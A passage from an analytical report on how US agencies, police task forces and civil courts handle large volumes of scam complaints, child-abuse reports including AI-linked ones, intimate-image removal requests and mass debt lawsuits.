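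The government has moved some enforcement capacity away from fraud, whereas the overload hypothesis assumes that capacity stays fixed. In 2025, field offices told FBI agents to expect to spend about a third of their time on immigration enforcement, according to a Reuters story that TRAC cites. Bantz (2026) reports in *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms* that tax fraud investigations fell by 63 per cent last year as the administration shifted agents to immigration.

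Prosecutors have also been short-staffed. In Bloomberg Law's *US Prosecutor in NY Says 2025 Was 'Reset' for White-Collar Crime* (2025), the head of the criminal division at the federal prosecutor's office in Brooklyn said, "If you have fewer people, you can bring fewer cases." She blamed a hiring freeze and a government shutdown, and said the office had since hired new staff.

Prosecutors took up 24 per cent of the white-collar cases referred to them in the first half of fiscal 2025, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in earlier years. Weaker referrals could explain part of that drop. But if the main cause was a lack of prosecutors, adding FBI agents would produce more referrals that prosecutors turn down.

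The difficulty of identifying scammers also limits prosecutions. Justice Department officials told GAO that this is the hardest part of prosecuting a scam, and it takes staff time too. An operation against one alleged network in San Diego in November 2025 took more than 100 law enforcement personnel. The FBI linked that network to over 500 suspected or confirmed victims and more than $40 million in losses. At that ratio of personnel to victims, a million complaints would need an implausible number of personnel.

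### Freezing the money within a day

The FBI can sometimes stop a fraudulent payment without finding the fraudster, through a procedure it calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. When a complaint describes a recent bank transfer, a team at the complaint centre checks whether the transfer meets its criteria, including a minimum amount. If it does, the team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. If the money has already moved to a second account, the team can also ask the bank holding that account to freeze it. For transfers abroad, the team works through the Treasury and foreign police.

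| Requests in 2025 | Number | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers within the United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Transfers abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

Reporting quickly is the most important thing a victim can do to recover the money. According to the FBI, the recovery rate is 80 per cent for transfers reported within 24 hours and falls to zero by 72 hours.

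A freeze can also protect the next victim. In March 2025, an elderly person in Missouri who was buying a property sent $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had the bank freeze the account. Its owner was a victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The bank recognised the account and warned the city's bank, which recalled the payment.

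The freeze team requested action on only about 0.4 per cent of the complaints the FBI received, and the average transfer was nearly $300,000. It froze $679 million, about 3 per cent of all reported losses. Older people benefited particularly little. Victims aged 60 or over reported losing $7.7 billion, and the requests on their behalf covered $65 million, less than 1 per cent of that.

The 58 per cent success rate would probably fall if the FBI asked for many more freezes, because the current cases are those reported quickly and involving a traceable bank account. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for $11.4 billion, more than half of all losses. Once that money reaches a wallet the scammer controls, no bank can freeze it.

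Through Operation Level Up, the FBI tries to stop scams in progress by finding and contacting people who are sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments. Agents reached 3,780 people in 2025, and 78 per cent didn't know they were being scammed. They stopped one woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. The FBI estimates that the calls saved $226 million that year, or about $60,000 a person. It can't know how much each person would otherwise have sent, but even a tenth of that saving per call would be a good return on an agent's time.

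### What the Federal Trade Commission can recover

The FTC brought 40 actions against fraudulent schemes in fiscal 2025, about one for every 75,000 reports. Each action may cover thousands of victims, so the agency did not necessarily ignore the other reports. But it has few people for the job. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that it had about 1,200 staff and planned to reduce that to about 1,100. Those staff also review mergers and enforce competition law.

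The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* has made refunds harder to obtain. For decades, the FTC had gone straight to federal court under section 13(b) of its founding Act and asked judges to stop schemes and order repayment to victims. In *AMG*, a case about deceptive payday loans, a lower court had ordered the lender's owner and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. The justices ruled unanimously that section 13(b) allows only injunctions against future conduct, not repayment for past conduct.

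The FTC can still seek refunds in two main ways. If the defendant broke an FTC rule, such as the telemarketing rule, the agency can ask a court for money directly. Otherwise it must first win a case before its own administrative judge, then go to court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The second route can take years, which gives a fraudster time to spend the money.

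The FTC has written new rules that partly restore its ability to seek refunds directly. One that took effect in 2024 bans impersonating a business or a government body, which covers many of the most common scams. Romance scams that involve neither kind of impersonation may still fall outside the rules.

Even with the old power, the FTC would need a defendant with money. It sent consumers $319 million in refunds in fiscal 2024, equal to roughly 2.6 per cent of the losses people reported that year, though the refunds came from older cases. As with robocalls, the agency got further with intermediaries it could find. Two of its largest scam-related settlements, worth $700 million together, were with companies that victims had used to wire money to scammers. The scammers weren't parties to either case.

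### Millions of complaints about credit reports

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has had the biggest surge in complaints of any of these agencies, but very little of the increase is about scams. It received about 1.7 million complaints in 2023 and 3.2 million in 2024. About 85 per cent of the 2024 total concerned credit reports, the files that companies such as Equifax, Experian and TransUnion keep on people's borrowing. GAO notes that the bureau supplied more complaints to the FTC's database than any other contributor in 2024, but only 1 per cent of the fraud complaints there.

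The credit-reporting companies blame much of the volume on credit-repair firms, which charge people to challenge unfavourable entries and can send the same letter for every client. This is plausible, since complaints are free to file and removing a bad debt from a client's credit record can be worth thousands of dollars to the client. AI makes sending complaints in bulk easier still because it can reword each letter.

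The evidence is harder to interpret than the companies suggest. Identical wording doesn't prove that a firm filed the complaint, because people also copy templates from the internet. A complaint written with help from a firm or a chatbot can still be true, since someone with a real error on their file may be bad at writing letters. A reliable estimate would require sampling complaints and checking with the people named in them to find out who filed each one and whether the entry was wrong.

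In the meantime, companies can use the label as a reason not to answer. In a January 2022 report, the consumer bureau criticised the three companies for no longer responding substantively to many complaints when they suspected that a third party was involved. The companies reported giving relief in under 2 per cent of the complaints covered in 2021, compared with nearly 25 per cent in 2019. The spread of mass filing could explain some of that fall, but the companies may also have dismissed complaints more readily.

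The bureau can take in a large number of complaints because it doesn't investigate most of them. It forwards each one to the company, which has 15 days for a first response and 60 for a final one. If complaints double, most of the extra work therefore falls on the companies, though the bureau's staff still have to check whether the companies' answers are honest.

In April 2025, the bureau's leaders tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its about 1,700 employees, but a federal judge blocked the dismissals. A much smaller bureau could still forward complaints by computer, but it would have fewer people to notice if a company answered 100,000 of them with the same paragraph.

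### The compound that moved

Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), reported by the Associated Press and the documentary series FRONTLINE, describes how a widower named Simon lost $800,000 to "Emily", a fictitious woman he met online. Simon reported the crime to his local police and the FBI, and says nothing came of it. The police told him to "kiss that money goodbye". Another scammer then offered to help him recover it for a fee. He still had to repay $185,000 he had borrowed and pay tax on the retirement savings he had withdrawn.

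Simon was one of 58 victims the journalists interviewed. Their losses ranged from several thousand dollars to $4 million, and the only one who recovered any money got it in a settlement with her bank. These people are not a random sample. Victims with large losses and bad experiences may be more willing to talk to a journalist, and someone whose transfer the FBI froze within a day might think they had little to tell. The interviews still help show what happens after a complaint, which the national totals leave out.

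The journalists used leaked documents and cryptocurrency addresses to trace Simon's money to a compound in Myanmar. The case had looked hopeless to the police, but people with the documents and months to spend on it could trace the money. That alone would not have put anyone in an American court, because the people who ran the scam were in Myanmar, which was in a civil war.

Local authorities have since destroyed much of that compound, but according to the journalists, many of the operations moved and new sites opened immediately. Myanmar's army had raided another well-known compound, KK Park, in October 2025. Starlink, the satellite internet company, said that autumn that it had cut off 2,500 of its kits. It is still Myanmar's largest internet provider, including for scam centres, according to The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused for global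 scams*.

The raids may still have done some good, since moving costs money and interrupts the scams, and some of the trafficked workers got out. But nobody has published a count of victims before and after the raids, so the evidence that operations moved doesn't show how much they shrank or grew.

### Taking the operators' money

The Justice Department set up a Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025 to pursue the leaders of scam compounds in Southeast Asia and cut off the American services the compounds use. The strike force announced at its launch that it had already seized more than $400 million in cryptocurrency, about 6 per cent of the $7.2 billion that people reported losing to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025. The FBI's annual report describes the strike force's targets but does not give the number of arrests or convictions.

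The largest case began a month earlier, when prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running compounds where trafficked workers carried out investment scams. They also sought forfeiture of about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which the government already held. The company denied wrongdoing. In January 2026, Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China, so an American jury may never hear the criminal case.

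The forfeiture can go ahead without him because it is a civil claim against the money. The sum is larger than all the cryptocurrency losses people reported to the FBI in 2025, but it doesn't show how much Prince Group took from its victims. The price of bitcoin had risen several times over since 2020, and prosecutors said some of the coins came from mining funded with criminal proceeds. To claim any of the money, victims would have to show that theirs went to this group, which is difficult after it has passed through dozens of wallets.

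One seizure on this scale can take away the profit from thousands of frauds, which individual prosecutions cannot do. But it depends on the operator keeping a fortune in a form that investigators can reach, and other operators now have good reason to spread their holdings more widely.

Co-operation with foreign police has produced more arrests. The FBI says its joint operations with Indian police led to about 175 arrests in 2025. In December, Indian police raided a call centre in Noida and arrested six people whom the FBI linked to more than 600 American victims and $48.7 million in losses. That is less than 2 per cent of the more than $2.9 billion Americans reported losing that year to the two types of scam most associated with call centres. Sixty such raids could reduce losses substantially if the callers didn't start again elsewhere. Where the local government protects the operators, there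 may be no raids at all.

### Thirteen agencies and no common plan

GAO found that at least 13 federal agencies work to counter scams, and none knew of a government-wide strategy for doing so. It recommended that the FBI lead the development of one. The FBI agreed, but there was still no strategy when a GAO director testified to Congress in March 2026 (Bagdoyan (2026), in *Consumer Protection*).

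In January 2026, the White House announced a new Justice Department division for fraud, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The FBI's annual report mentions a recent executive order on cybercrime, fraud and foreign scam centres. In September, the Associated Press and FRONTLINE found that the administration and Congress were pursuing new options, but that victims still had little recourse.

A common plan could fix some of the problems GAO found. FBI officials acknowledged that agencies have no formal way to check whether they are investigating the same people, and a shared system could prevent duplicate work. A common plan could also stop the FTC and a gift card company from sending victims back and forth. Treasury officials warned that agencies with overlapping powers may find it hard to follow one plan, but the agencies should be able to agree on who responds to a gift card complaint.

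Coordination will not provide the investigators and prosecutors that agencies lack. The FBI told GAO that it would need more money, more staff, new legal powers and better tools for tracing cryptocurrency to carry out a strategy. The FTC said a strategy could help if significant resources came with it.

It would also be hard to tell whether the strategy worked. GAO asked the agencies to agree on a definition of a scam and produce one national estimate of how many people scams affect. The FBI objected to both, partly because each agency classifies fraud differently. Without an estimate that includes unreported scams, a rise in complaints could mean either that fraud has got worse or that more victims know where to report it.

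## AI-made abusive images and harassment: reports that outnumber investigators

Someone who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, or poses online as a former partner to humiliate her, usually takes no money, so there is no transfer for a bank to freeze. The victim mostly wants the material removed and the perpetrator stopped. The platforms that carry the pictures and messages are the intermediaries best placed to help. When the victim is a child, American platforms also have to report what they find, and those reports are the best source of figures on how such cases get from companies to detectives.

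### From a platform to a task force

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit funded mostly by the US government, runs the CyberTipline, a national reporting channel. American companies must report to it any child sexual abuse material, attempts to entice a child, or child sex trafficking they become aware of on their services. Companies find much of this material through voluntary searches. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the channel received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Only about 170,000 came from the public, and five companies sent more than three-quarters of the rest.

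NCMEC tries to work out where each user was and passes the report to police there. About 77 per cent of the 2025 reports concerned users outside the United States. About 1.9 million were linked to a particular American state, and most such reports go to one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, networks of mainly state and local police. A task force can investigate a report itself, hand it to a local department or close it.

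NCMEC also does some of the triage. It labels a report a "referral" if the company has supplied enough information for police to act, and "informational" if the report has too little detail or police have already seen the image many times. In 2025 it marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent.

The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of victims or offenders, because hundreds of reports can concern one person and a single report can contain many files.

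### Reports that look alike

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn et al., 2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, draws on interviews with 66 people from platforms, NCMEC, police forces, prosecutors' offices and other parts of the system. Officers said they were overwhelmed by the volume of reports, but the researchers concluded that choosing which reports to investigate was the greater difficulty. For example, two reports might each describe a user who uploaded one old image. Investigating one would lead nowhere, while investigating the other would uncover a child whom the uploader was abusing, and an officer could not tell from the reports which was which.

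*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes an imaginary detective who arrives at work to find eight new reports. One concerns a user called bobthecat4. After half an hour on it, she realises she has already sent a colleague a report about bobthecat3, who is the same man. Three more contain a well-known meme that is illegal to share but is passed around as a bad joke. Closing those takes her 15 minutes, which the company that reported them could have saved her by ticking a box marked "Potential Meme".

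Another report contains a file the detective can't open. The platform's software matched it to a known image by its hash, a sort of digital fingerprint, but no employee viewed the file. Some American courts have held that police then need a search warrant to view it. NCMEC can't look first because a court has ruled that it counts as part of the government for this purpose. The detective gets a warrant, opens the file and finds the same meme.

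The same body of law makes it risky for NCMEC to tell companies how to write better reports. If it directed their searches, a court might treat the companies as government agents too and exclude the evidence they found. Many platforms therefore had to learn from other companies what police need. Some did not put engineers on the problem, and sent reports without basic details such as the internet address used for the upload.

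Fraud squads face a similar problem, but a bad choice about which reports to read does more harm here, because an unread report about an image may concern abuse that is still happening, whereas the money in a fraud report is usually already gone.

### What has changed since the study

Platforms once had to keep reported material for only 90 days. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* noted that the material was often gone by the time police asked for more information. The REPORT Act, which Congress passed in the week after the study came out, extended the period to a year. This gives an overloaded task force more time to request evidence before it disappears, much as a longer statute of limitations gives prosecutors of pandemic fraud more time to file charges.

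The same Act also increased the number of reports by requiring companies to report enticement and trafficking. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says platforms sent 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, and attributes the rise directly to the new requirement. Enticement reports more than doubled in a year to 1.4 million, partly for the same reason. A change in the law can therefore produce a surge as large as any attributed to AI, even if offenders' behavior stays the same.

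Reports fall when companies stop scanning. European Union privacy rules blocked voluntary scanning from December 2020 until lawmakers made an exception, and reports about EU countries fell by about 58 per cent during that time, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The exception lapsed in April 2026, and the EU announced in July that it would reinstate it.

The quality of reports is still uneven. More than 10 per cent of the industry's reports in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC now publicly names the worst companies, and says three of the twelve on its latest list (Amazon's AI division, Grindr and xAI) improved significantly in early 2026. It is also rebuilding its reporting software, but that will take several years.

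### How 1.5 million AI reports became 400,000

NCMEC began counting reports linked to generative AI in 2023. It has given two very different totals for 2025, the latest full year. The lower one comes from its *Generative AI (GAI)* page, which it has revised since the first announcement.

| Year | Reports linked to generative AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
| 2025, as announced in March 2026 | more than 1.5 million |
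| 2025, revised | more than 400,000 |

Nearly all the difference comes from Amazon. The company scanned billions of files from the public web before using them to train its AI models, removed anything that might be abusive and reported it. Each report carried the CyberTipline's "Generative AI" label, although Amazon said none of the material was made by AI.

Few people outside the two organisations knew this at first. NCMEC (2025) announced that AI-related reports had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, and news stories described a flood of AI-made images. The explanation emerged only in January 2026, in Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). The same day, Riana Pfefferkorn, one of the Stanford researchers, pointed out in her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick that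 one box for anything from a newly made image to an old one found in training data. She blamed NCMEC for the form and Amazon for sending reports with almost no detail. Amazon said in its defence that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable, as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 reports and found that 99.6 per cent were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and withdrew the rest. At five minutes each, checking the withdrawn reports would have taken some 91,000 hours, or about 50 years for one person. Amazon's software produced them at almost no cost, so a well-meaning company can overload a reporting system as easily as an offender can.

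The reports that remain fall into these groups.

| What the 2025 reports describe | Number |
|---|---|
| Users putting an abusive file into an AI tool, or altering one, without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
| Users uploading a file and typing a prompt to try to generate abusive material | more than 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as abusive chats | more than 3,000 |
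| Abusive material found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | more than 200,000 |

The first four rows cover about 185,000 reports of something a user did. The training-data reports don't concern a user's actions, and half of the reports in the revised total are too vague to classify.

The 2024 total also needs correcting before anyone can measure growth. Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 reports that year. If they all carried the AI label, only about 36,000 of the 67,000 came from anyone else, and reports of what users did with AI rose at least fivefold in 2025. That is a steep rise, but far less than the 22-fold increase first announced. Some of the rise must also reflect AI companies getting better at spotting misuse of their own tools, and an attempt that a company blocked and reported may not have produced an image.

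Counting the files themselves gives a lower figure. NCMEC's staff have classed about 158,000 images and videos as AI-made since 2023. Even if all of them had arrived in 2025, they would be under 0.3 per cent of the 61.8 million files companies sent that year. The staff surely miss some, since the best fakes are hard to tell from photographs. The companies flagged only about 11,000 files as AI-made over the same three years, so they miss far more than the staff do.

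Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, a hotline that finds abusive images and gets them removed, identified 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, more than the 4,512 it identified in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

### Why a new image takes longer

AI-made images could strain investigators disproportionately. Offenders share the same pictures repeatedly, so once NCMEC's staff have labelled one, software can recognise later copies. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images companies reported in 2025 were unique. A newly generated image matches nothing on file, so somebody has to look at it and may then have to work out whether the child exists.

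The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-made material from 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Other cases involve classmates who used a "nudify" app, which turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Police can find these offenders much more easily than a caller in a foreign scam compound, so more investigators would probably produce more results here than in most kinds of online fraud.

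### More investigations for slightly less money

The Justice Department's juvenile justice office (OJJDP) funds the task forces and publishes their results. The 2023 figures below come from its *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program* (2025), and the 2024 figures come from a later version.

| Fiscal year | Federal funding | Investigations | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $40.8 million | about 184,700 | more than 10,800 |
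| 2024 | $39.9 million | about 203,500 | more than 12,600 |

Investigations rose by 10 per cent and arrests by about 17 per cent while funding fell by 2 per cent, so the task forces evidently had some spare capacity. Federal funding came to about $196 per investigation in 2024, but this covers only part of the cost because local departments employ many of the officers.

Comparing the 14-fold growth in AI-linked reports between 2023 and 2024 with a 10 per cent rise in investigations would exaggerate the gap, because many of those reports gave police nothing to investigate. A fairer comparison is between arrests and all the reports that task forces receive. Task forces received 908,762 reports in 2023, of which NCMEC considered 670,491 actionable. Even if every arrest began with a report, about one in 84 of the reports received, or 1.2 per cent, led to an arrest.

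Grossman and colleagues quote higher estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest, between 5 and 7.6 per cent. One came from congressional testimony and the other from an officer they interviewed. The national totals don't support either figure, but about 5.8 per cent of investigations led to an arrest in 2023, so the estimates may describe investigations rather than reports. An arrest is not the only useful result. One officer estimated that 3.8 per cent of his state's reports in 2022 led police to rescue a child or reach one who was being blackmailed.

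Indiana's task force received 29,635 reports in 2025, 38 per cent more than the year before, and opened 3,164 investigations, according to Giant FM. Over roughly the same period it grew by 11 per cent, from 470 officers to 520. Reports per officer therefore rose by about a quarter, even though the governor had made the task force a priority. WIBC reported nearly 500 arrests and more than 120 children rescued from continuing abuse.

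Congress renewed the legal basis for the national task force programme in the defence act for 2026, as Senator Cornyn announced. That lets Congress keep funding the task forces, but separate spending laws set the amount.

### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

Adults had much less protection under federal law until President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers real pictures and "digital forgeries", which are fakes that a reasonable person would take for real, made with AI or other software. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. These provisions took effect immediately.

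The other part of the Act lets people have images of themselves removed without anyone having to find the offender. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' material have had to offer a way to request removal. The person pictured, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states that the person pictured did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

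This deadline is demanding by past standards. In 2025, before it applied, platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove images after a notice from NCMEC. NCMEC runs an older, voluntary service, also called Take It Down, for pictures taken before a person turned 18. The service gives participating platforms a hash of each picture so they can find copies. It received more than 130,000 requests in 2025, covering 273,000 images and videos.

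The Federal Trade Commission enforces the 48-hour rule and can ask a court to fine a platform that breaks it. The commission already has few staff for its fraud work, and it brought 40 actions against fraudulent schemes in fiscal 2025. If platforms received 130,000 requests a year and met the deadline for 99 per cent of them, they would still miss it 1,300 times. The commission will have to look for platforms that fail repeatedly, and a victim whose single request was ignored may wait a long time for help.

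The threat of a fine may be enough for large American platforms, which can afford lawyers and have a reputation to protect. A foreign site that exists to host such pictures can ignore both the request and the fine. The duty to remove identical copies also does little against someone who generates a slightly different fake each day, since the victim would have to report each one.

The deadline also puts lawful speech at risk. A platform that removes a picture in good faith is protected from lawsuits over the removal, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. Because refusing a valid request risks a penalty, platforms have good reason to comply without checking closely. Someone could exploit this by sending thousands of false requests to get a critic's pictures removed, and AI would make them easy to write.

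### Fifteen months for one recording

Prosecutors have won cases over AI-assisted harassment, but the cases take much longer than the offences. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which the principal of a high school near Baltimore seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats. Police had outside experts examine the recording, concluded that it was an AI-made fake, and arrested the school's athletic director in April. A year later the athletic director accepted a conviction for disrupting school operations, without admitting guilt, and was sentenced to four months in jail. The sentence came 15 months after the recording spread, even though the suspect worked in the same building as the victim.

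A case in Bolton, England, took about 16 months from arrest to sentence. The defendant had used AI-assisted software to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abusive images, and in October 2024 a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

Stalking can go on for years before a prosecution. In early 2025 a man in Massachusetts agreed to plead guilty to a seven-year campaign against a university professor. He had set up chatbots that posed as her and invited strangers to her home. A chatbot can hold such conversations all day with anyone who writes to it, so a stalker no longer has to keep them up himself.

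AI-made images also raise new legal questions. In May 2024, federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man over obscene AI-made images of children, after Instagram reported his account to the CyberTipline. Nine months later, a judge dismissed the possession charge because the Supreme Court has long protected possessing obscene material at home when no real child is involved. The other charges stood, and the government appealed the dismissal. Prosecutors had to spend time on an argument that would not arise with a photograph of a real child.

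Police solved these cases and journalists noticed them, so the typical case may take longer or never reach court. They were still fast compared with fraud cases in England and Wales, which take more than 626 days on average just to reach a charge. The New Hampshire call in Biden's cloned voice led to an acquittal 17 months later.

Financial sextortion, in which someone obtains or fakes a sexual picture and demands money to keep it private, is closer to ordinary fraud. NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of it in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. Many offenders work from abroad. Grossman and colleagues describe an imaginary detective who sends help to the victim but gives up on finding the blackmailer, who is probably in West Africa.

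Police can sometimes catch blackmailers who operate from abroad. Two Nigerian brothers blackmailed a teenage boy in Michigan who took his own life in March 2022. They used a hacked social media account and a real picture, without any AI. The United States had the brothers extradited, and in September 2024 a judge sentenced each to 17 and a half years in prison. The case took 30 months from the boy's death to the sentencing, and two governments had to co-operate.

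## Mass-produced claims in civil courts: debt suits, false affidavits and AI-written filings

A civil court generally has to accept any lawsuit that meets the formal requirements, whereas a police task force can close a report it has no time for. Anyone who can file lawsuits cheaply can create a lot of work for a court. Long before chatbots, debt collectors did this in American state courts using databases and standard forms. The courts kept up mainly by spending very little time on each case, which made two kinds of fraud easy to miss.

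### Suits that nobody answers

A typical debt suit starts with an unpaid credit card. The bank writes off the balance and may sell it cheaply to a debt buyer, a company that collects old debts for profit. The buyer sues, often with the same form it uses for thousands of other people. If the defendant doesn't respond in time, the court can rule for the buyer, which is called a default judgment. The buyer can then take money from the defendant's wages or bank account.

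Debt suits grew from 1 in 9 civil cases in state courts in 1993 to 1 in 4 by 2013, when collectors filed about 4 million, according to *Growth in Debt Lawsuits Presents Challenges for Courts, Consumers* (2020) by the non-profit Pew Charitable Trusts. Nearly all the plaintiffs had lawyers, but fewer than 10 per cent of defendants did, the same report found. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) estimates that collectors filed up to 4.7 million suits in 2022.

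Most of these cases go uncontested. The figures in the table come from Pew Charitable Trusts' *Effects of Debt Lawsuits on Civil Courts—and Consumers—Obscured by Lack of Data* (2020), Petersburg Pilot's *The number of debt collection cases in Alaska state courts is soaring* (2025), Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation*, and GBH's *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60% in two years in Mass. courts* (2026).

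| Place and period | Result |
|---|---|
| Places with data in Pew's 2020 study | default judgment in more than 70% of cases |
| Oregon, 2017 to 2023 | default judgment in almost 70% |
| California's largest counties, 2009 to 2020 | judgment for the creditor in 57%, by default or otherwise |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | default judgment in 56% |

Only 4 per cent of the Oregon defendants responded, so about a quarter of the cases ended some other way without a response. Presumably some defendants paid and some collectors gave up.

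Debt suits have risen sharply again. St. Louis County, Missouri, had about twice as many in 2025 as in 2019, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). In the four states with data on who sued, the debt buyer LVNV Funding filed nearly five times as many cases as in 2019 and accounted for 23 per cent of the total. Collectors in Los Angeles and one other county filed more than 182,000 claims in 2025, up nearly 30 per cent in a year, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Lawsuits surged in already busy L.A. courts in 2025*.

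The report behind the Los Angeles figures attributes the rise partly to automation and AI and partly to economic pressures. That is plausible for an industry that already files from templates, but nobody has measured how much of the rise is due to software. Household debt is at a record high, and LVNV may simply have bought more debts.

### One affidavit a minute

An affidavit is a sworn written statement that a court can accept in place of a witness. In a debt or foreclosure case, an employee of the company typically swears that they checked the records and confirmed the amount owed. If the defendant doesn't respond, the affidavit may be nearly all the evidence the court has.

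In 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for a Maine woman at risk of losing her home, questioned Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC, under oath. Stephan said he signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month and did not check the details he was swearing to. At that rate, a full-time employee has about a minute for each document. Journalists called the practice "robo-signing". Debt buyers did it too. In an Ohio case decided in 2009, an employee of Midland, one of the largest debt buyers, testified to signing 200 to 400 affidavits a day.

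GMAC paused evictions in 23 states, other large lenders halted foreclosures, and the attorneys general of all 50 states began a joint investigation. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, which collect payments and handle foreclosures, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was relief for current borrowers, such as reduced loan balances. About $1.5 billion went to people who had already lost their homes, a little under $1,500 each. The servicers also had to ensure that anyone signing an affidavit had reviewed the records.

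The settlement did not establish which foreclosures had been wrong. Many of the borrowers were behind on their payments, and in their cases the only false claim was that somebody had checked. But a court that relies on that claim cannot tell them from borrowers who had paid.

Criminal charges were rare. The main exception was Lorraine Brown, an executive at DocX, who received a five-year prison sentence in 2013 over more than a million documents with forged or false signatures. Her case shows that one prosecution can cover a very large number of false documents when a single business produces them all.

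### Papers that never arrived

A lawsuit is fair only if the defendant knows about it. Plaintiffs usually hire a process server to deliver the papers and swear that they were delivered. A server who earns a small fee for each delivery can make more by throwing the papers away and lying under oath, a fraud lawyers call "sewer service". The victims often learn of the suit when money is taken from their wages or their bank card stops working.

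In 2009 New York's attorney general investigated American Legal Process, a Long Island company, and found that its process servers had claimed to be in several places at once. He sued to overturn about 100,000 default judgments. In a separate class action against a debt buyer, its law firm and a process-serving company, the servers' records showed them at two or more addresses at the same time on hundreds of occasions. The defendants settled for about $59 million.

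A judge looking at one of these cases would have seen a properly completed form. The fraud became obvious only when someone compared forms from many cases, much as investigators link fraud reports that share a bank account. New York City now requires process servers to record their location electronically, and Pew Charitable Trusts recommends GPS checks elsewhere. GPS can show that a server went to an address, but not that the defendant still lived there.

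### Four minutes a case

After these scandals, several states required debt buyers to file better evidence. California's law requires proof of who has owned the debt, how much was owed and when the defendant last paid. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the Superior Court of Los Angeles enforces those rules.

Only 6 per cent of defendants in the court's debt cases respond. The court's lawyers manually review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each. In that time they are supposed to check more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

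Law students trained for the study reviewed 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, spending 14 minutes on each and following guidelines written with the court. Three students checked each case independently, and the researchers used the majority view. In 4 per cent of the cases, defects such as a debt too old to sue over should have prevented a judgment. The amount should have been lower in 10 per cent, and 32 per cent needed corrections before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court should have rejected six on these grounds but had rejected none.

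If the 4 per cent holds for all 30,000 requests, the court wrongly grants about 1,200 judgments a year. The sample was small and covered only debt buyers, so the real number could be half or twice that. A defendant may also still owe money even if the file is defective. But these cases had passed the court's review under a law meant to stop such errors. Virginia and Washington passed similar laws in 2026, which may make little difference unless someone has time to read the documents.

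At four minutes each, 30,000 reviews take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. At fourteen minutes each, they would take about 7,000 hours, a year's work for three and a half people. The largest trial court in the United States could check these cases much more carefully by hiring two or three more lawyers, so a shortage of judges can't be the whole explanation for the errors.

The researchers also built software that finds the relevant passages and recommends whether each requirement is met. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it made almost half as many errors and took about a quarter less time over each requirement. The clearest gain was in spotting judgments that should have been smaller, where students with the software caught 17 of 18 and those without it caught 11. For cases that should have been rejected outright, they caught nine of 11 instead of eight, a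 difference too small to mean much. The students had up to ten minutes a case, so the results may not carry over to staff who have four minutes.

Courts could instead monitor the plaintiffs. The Debt Collection Lab's *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits* found that in three of the four places it studied, less than 1 per cent of plaintiffs filed more than half of the lawsuits. A court could audit a random sample of each of these companies' cases and pause the rest if too many failed. A debt buyer needs the court's continued co-operation to get paid, whereas robocallers can vanish and start again under a new name.

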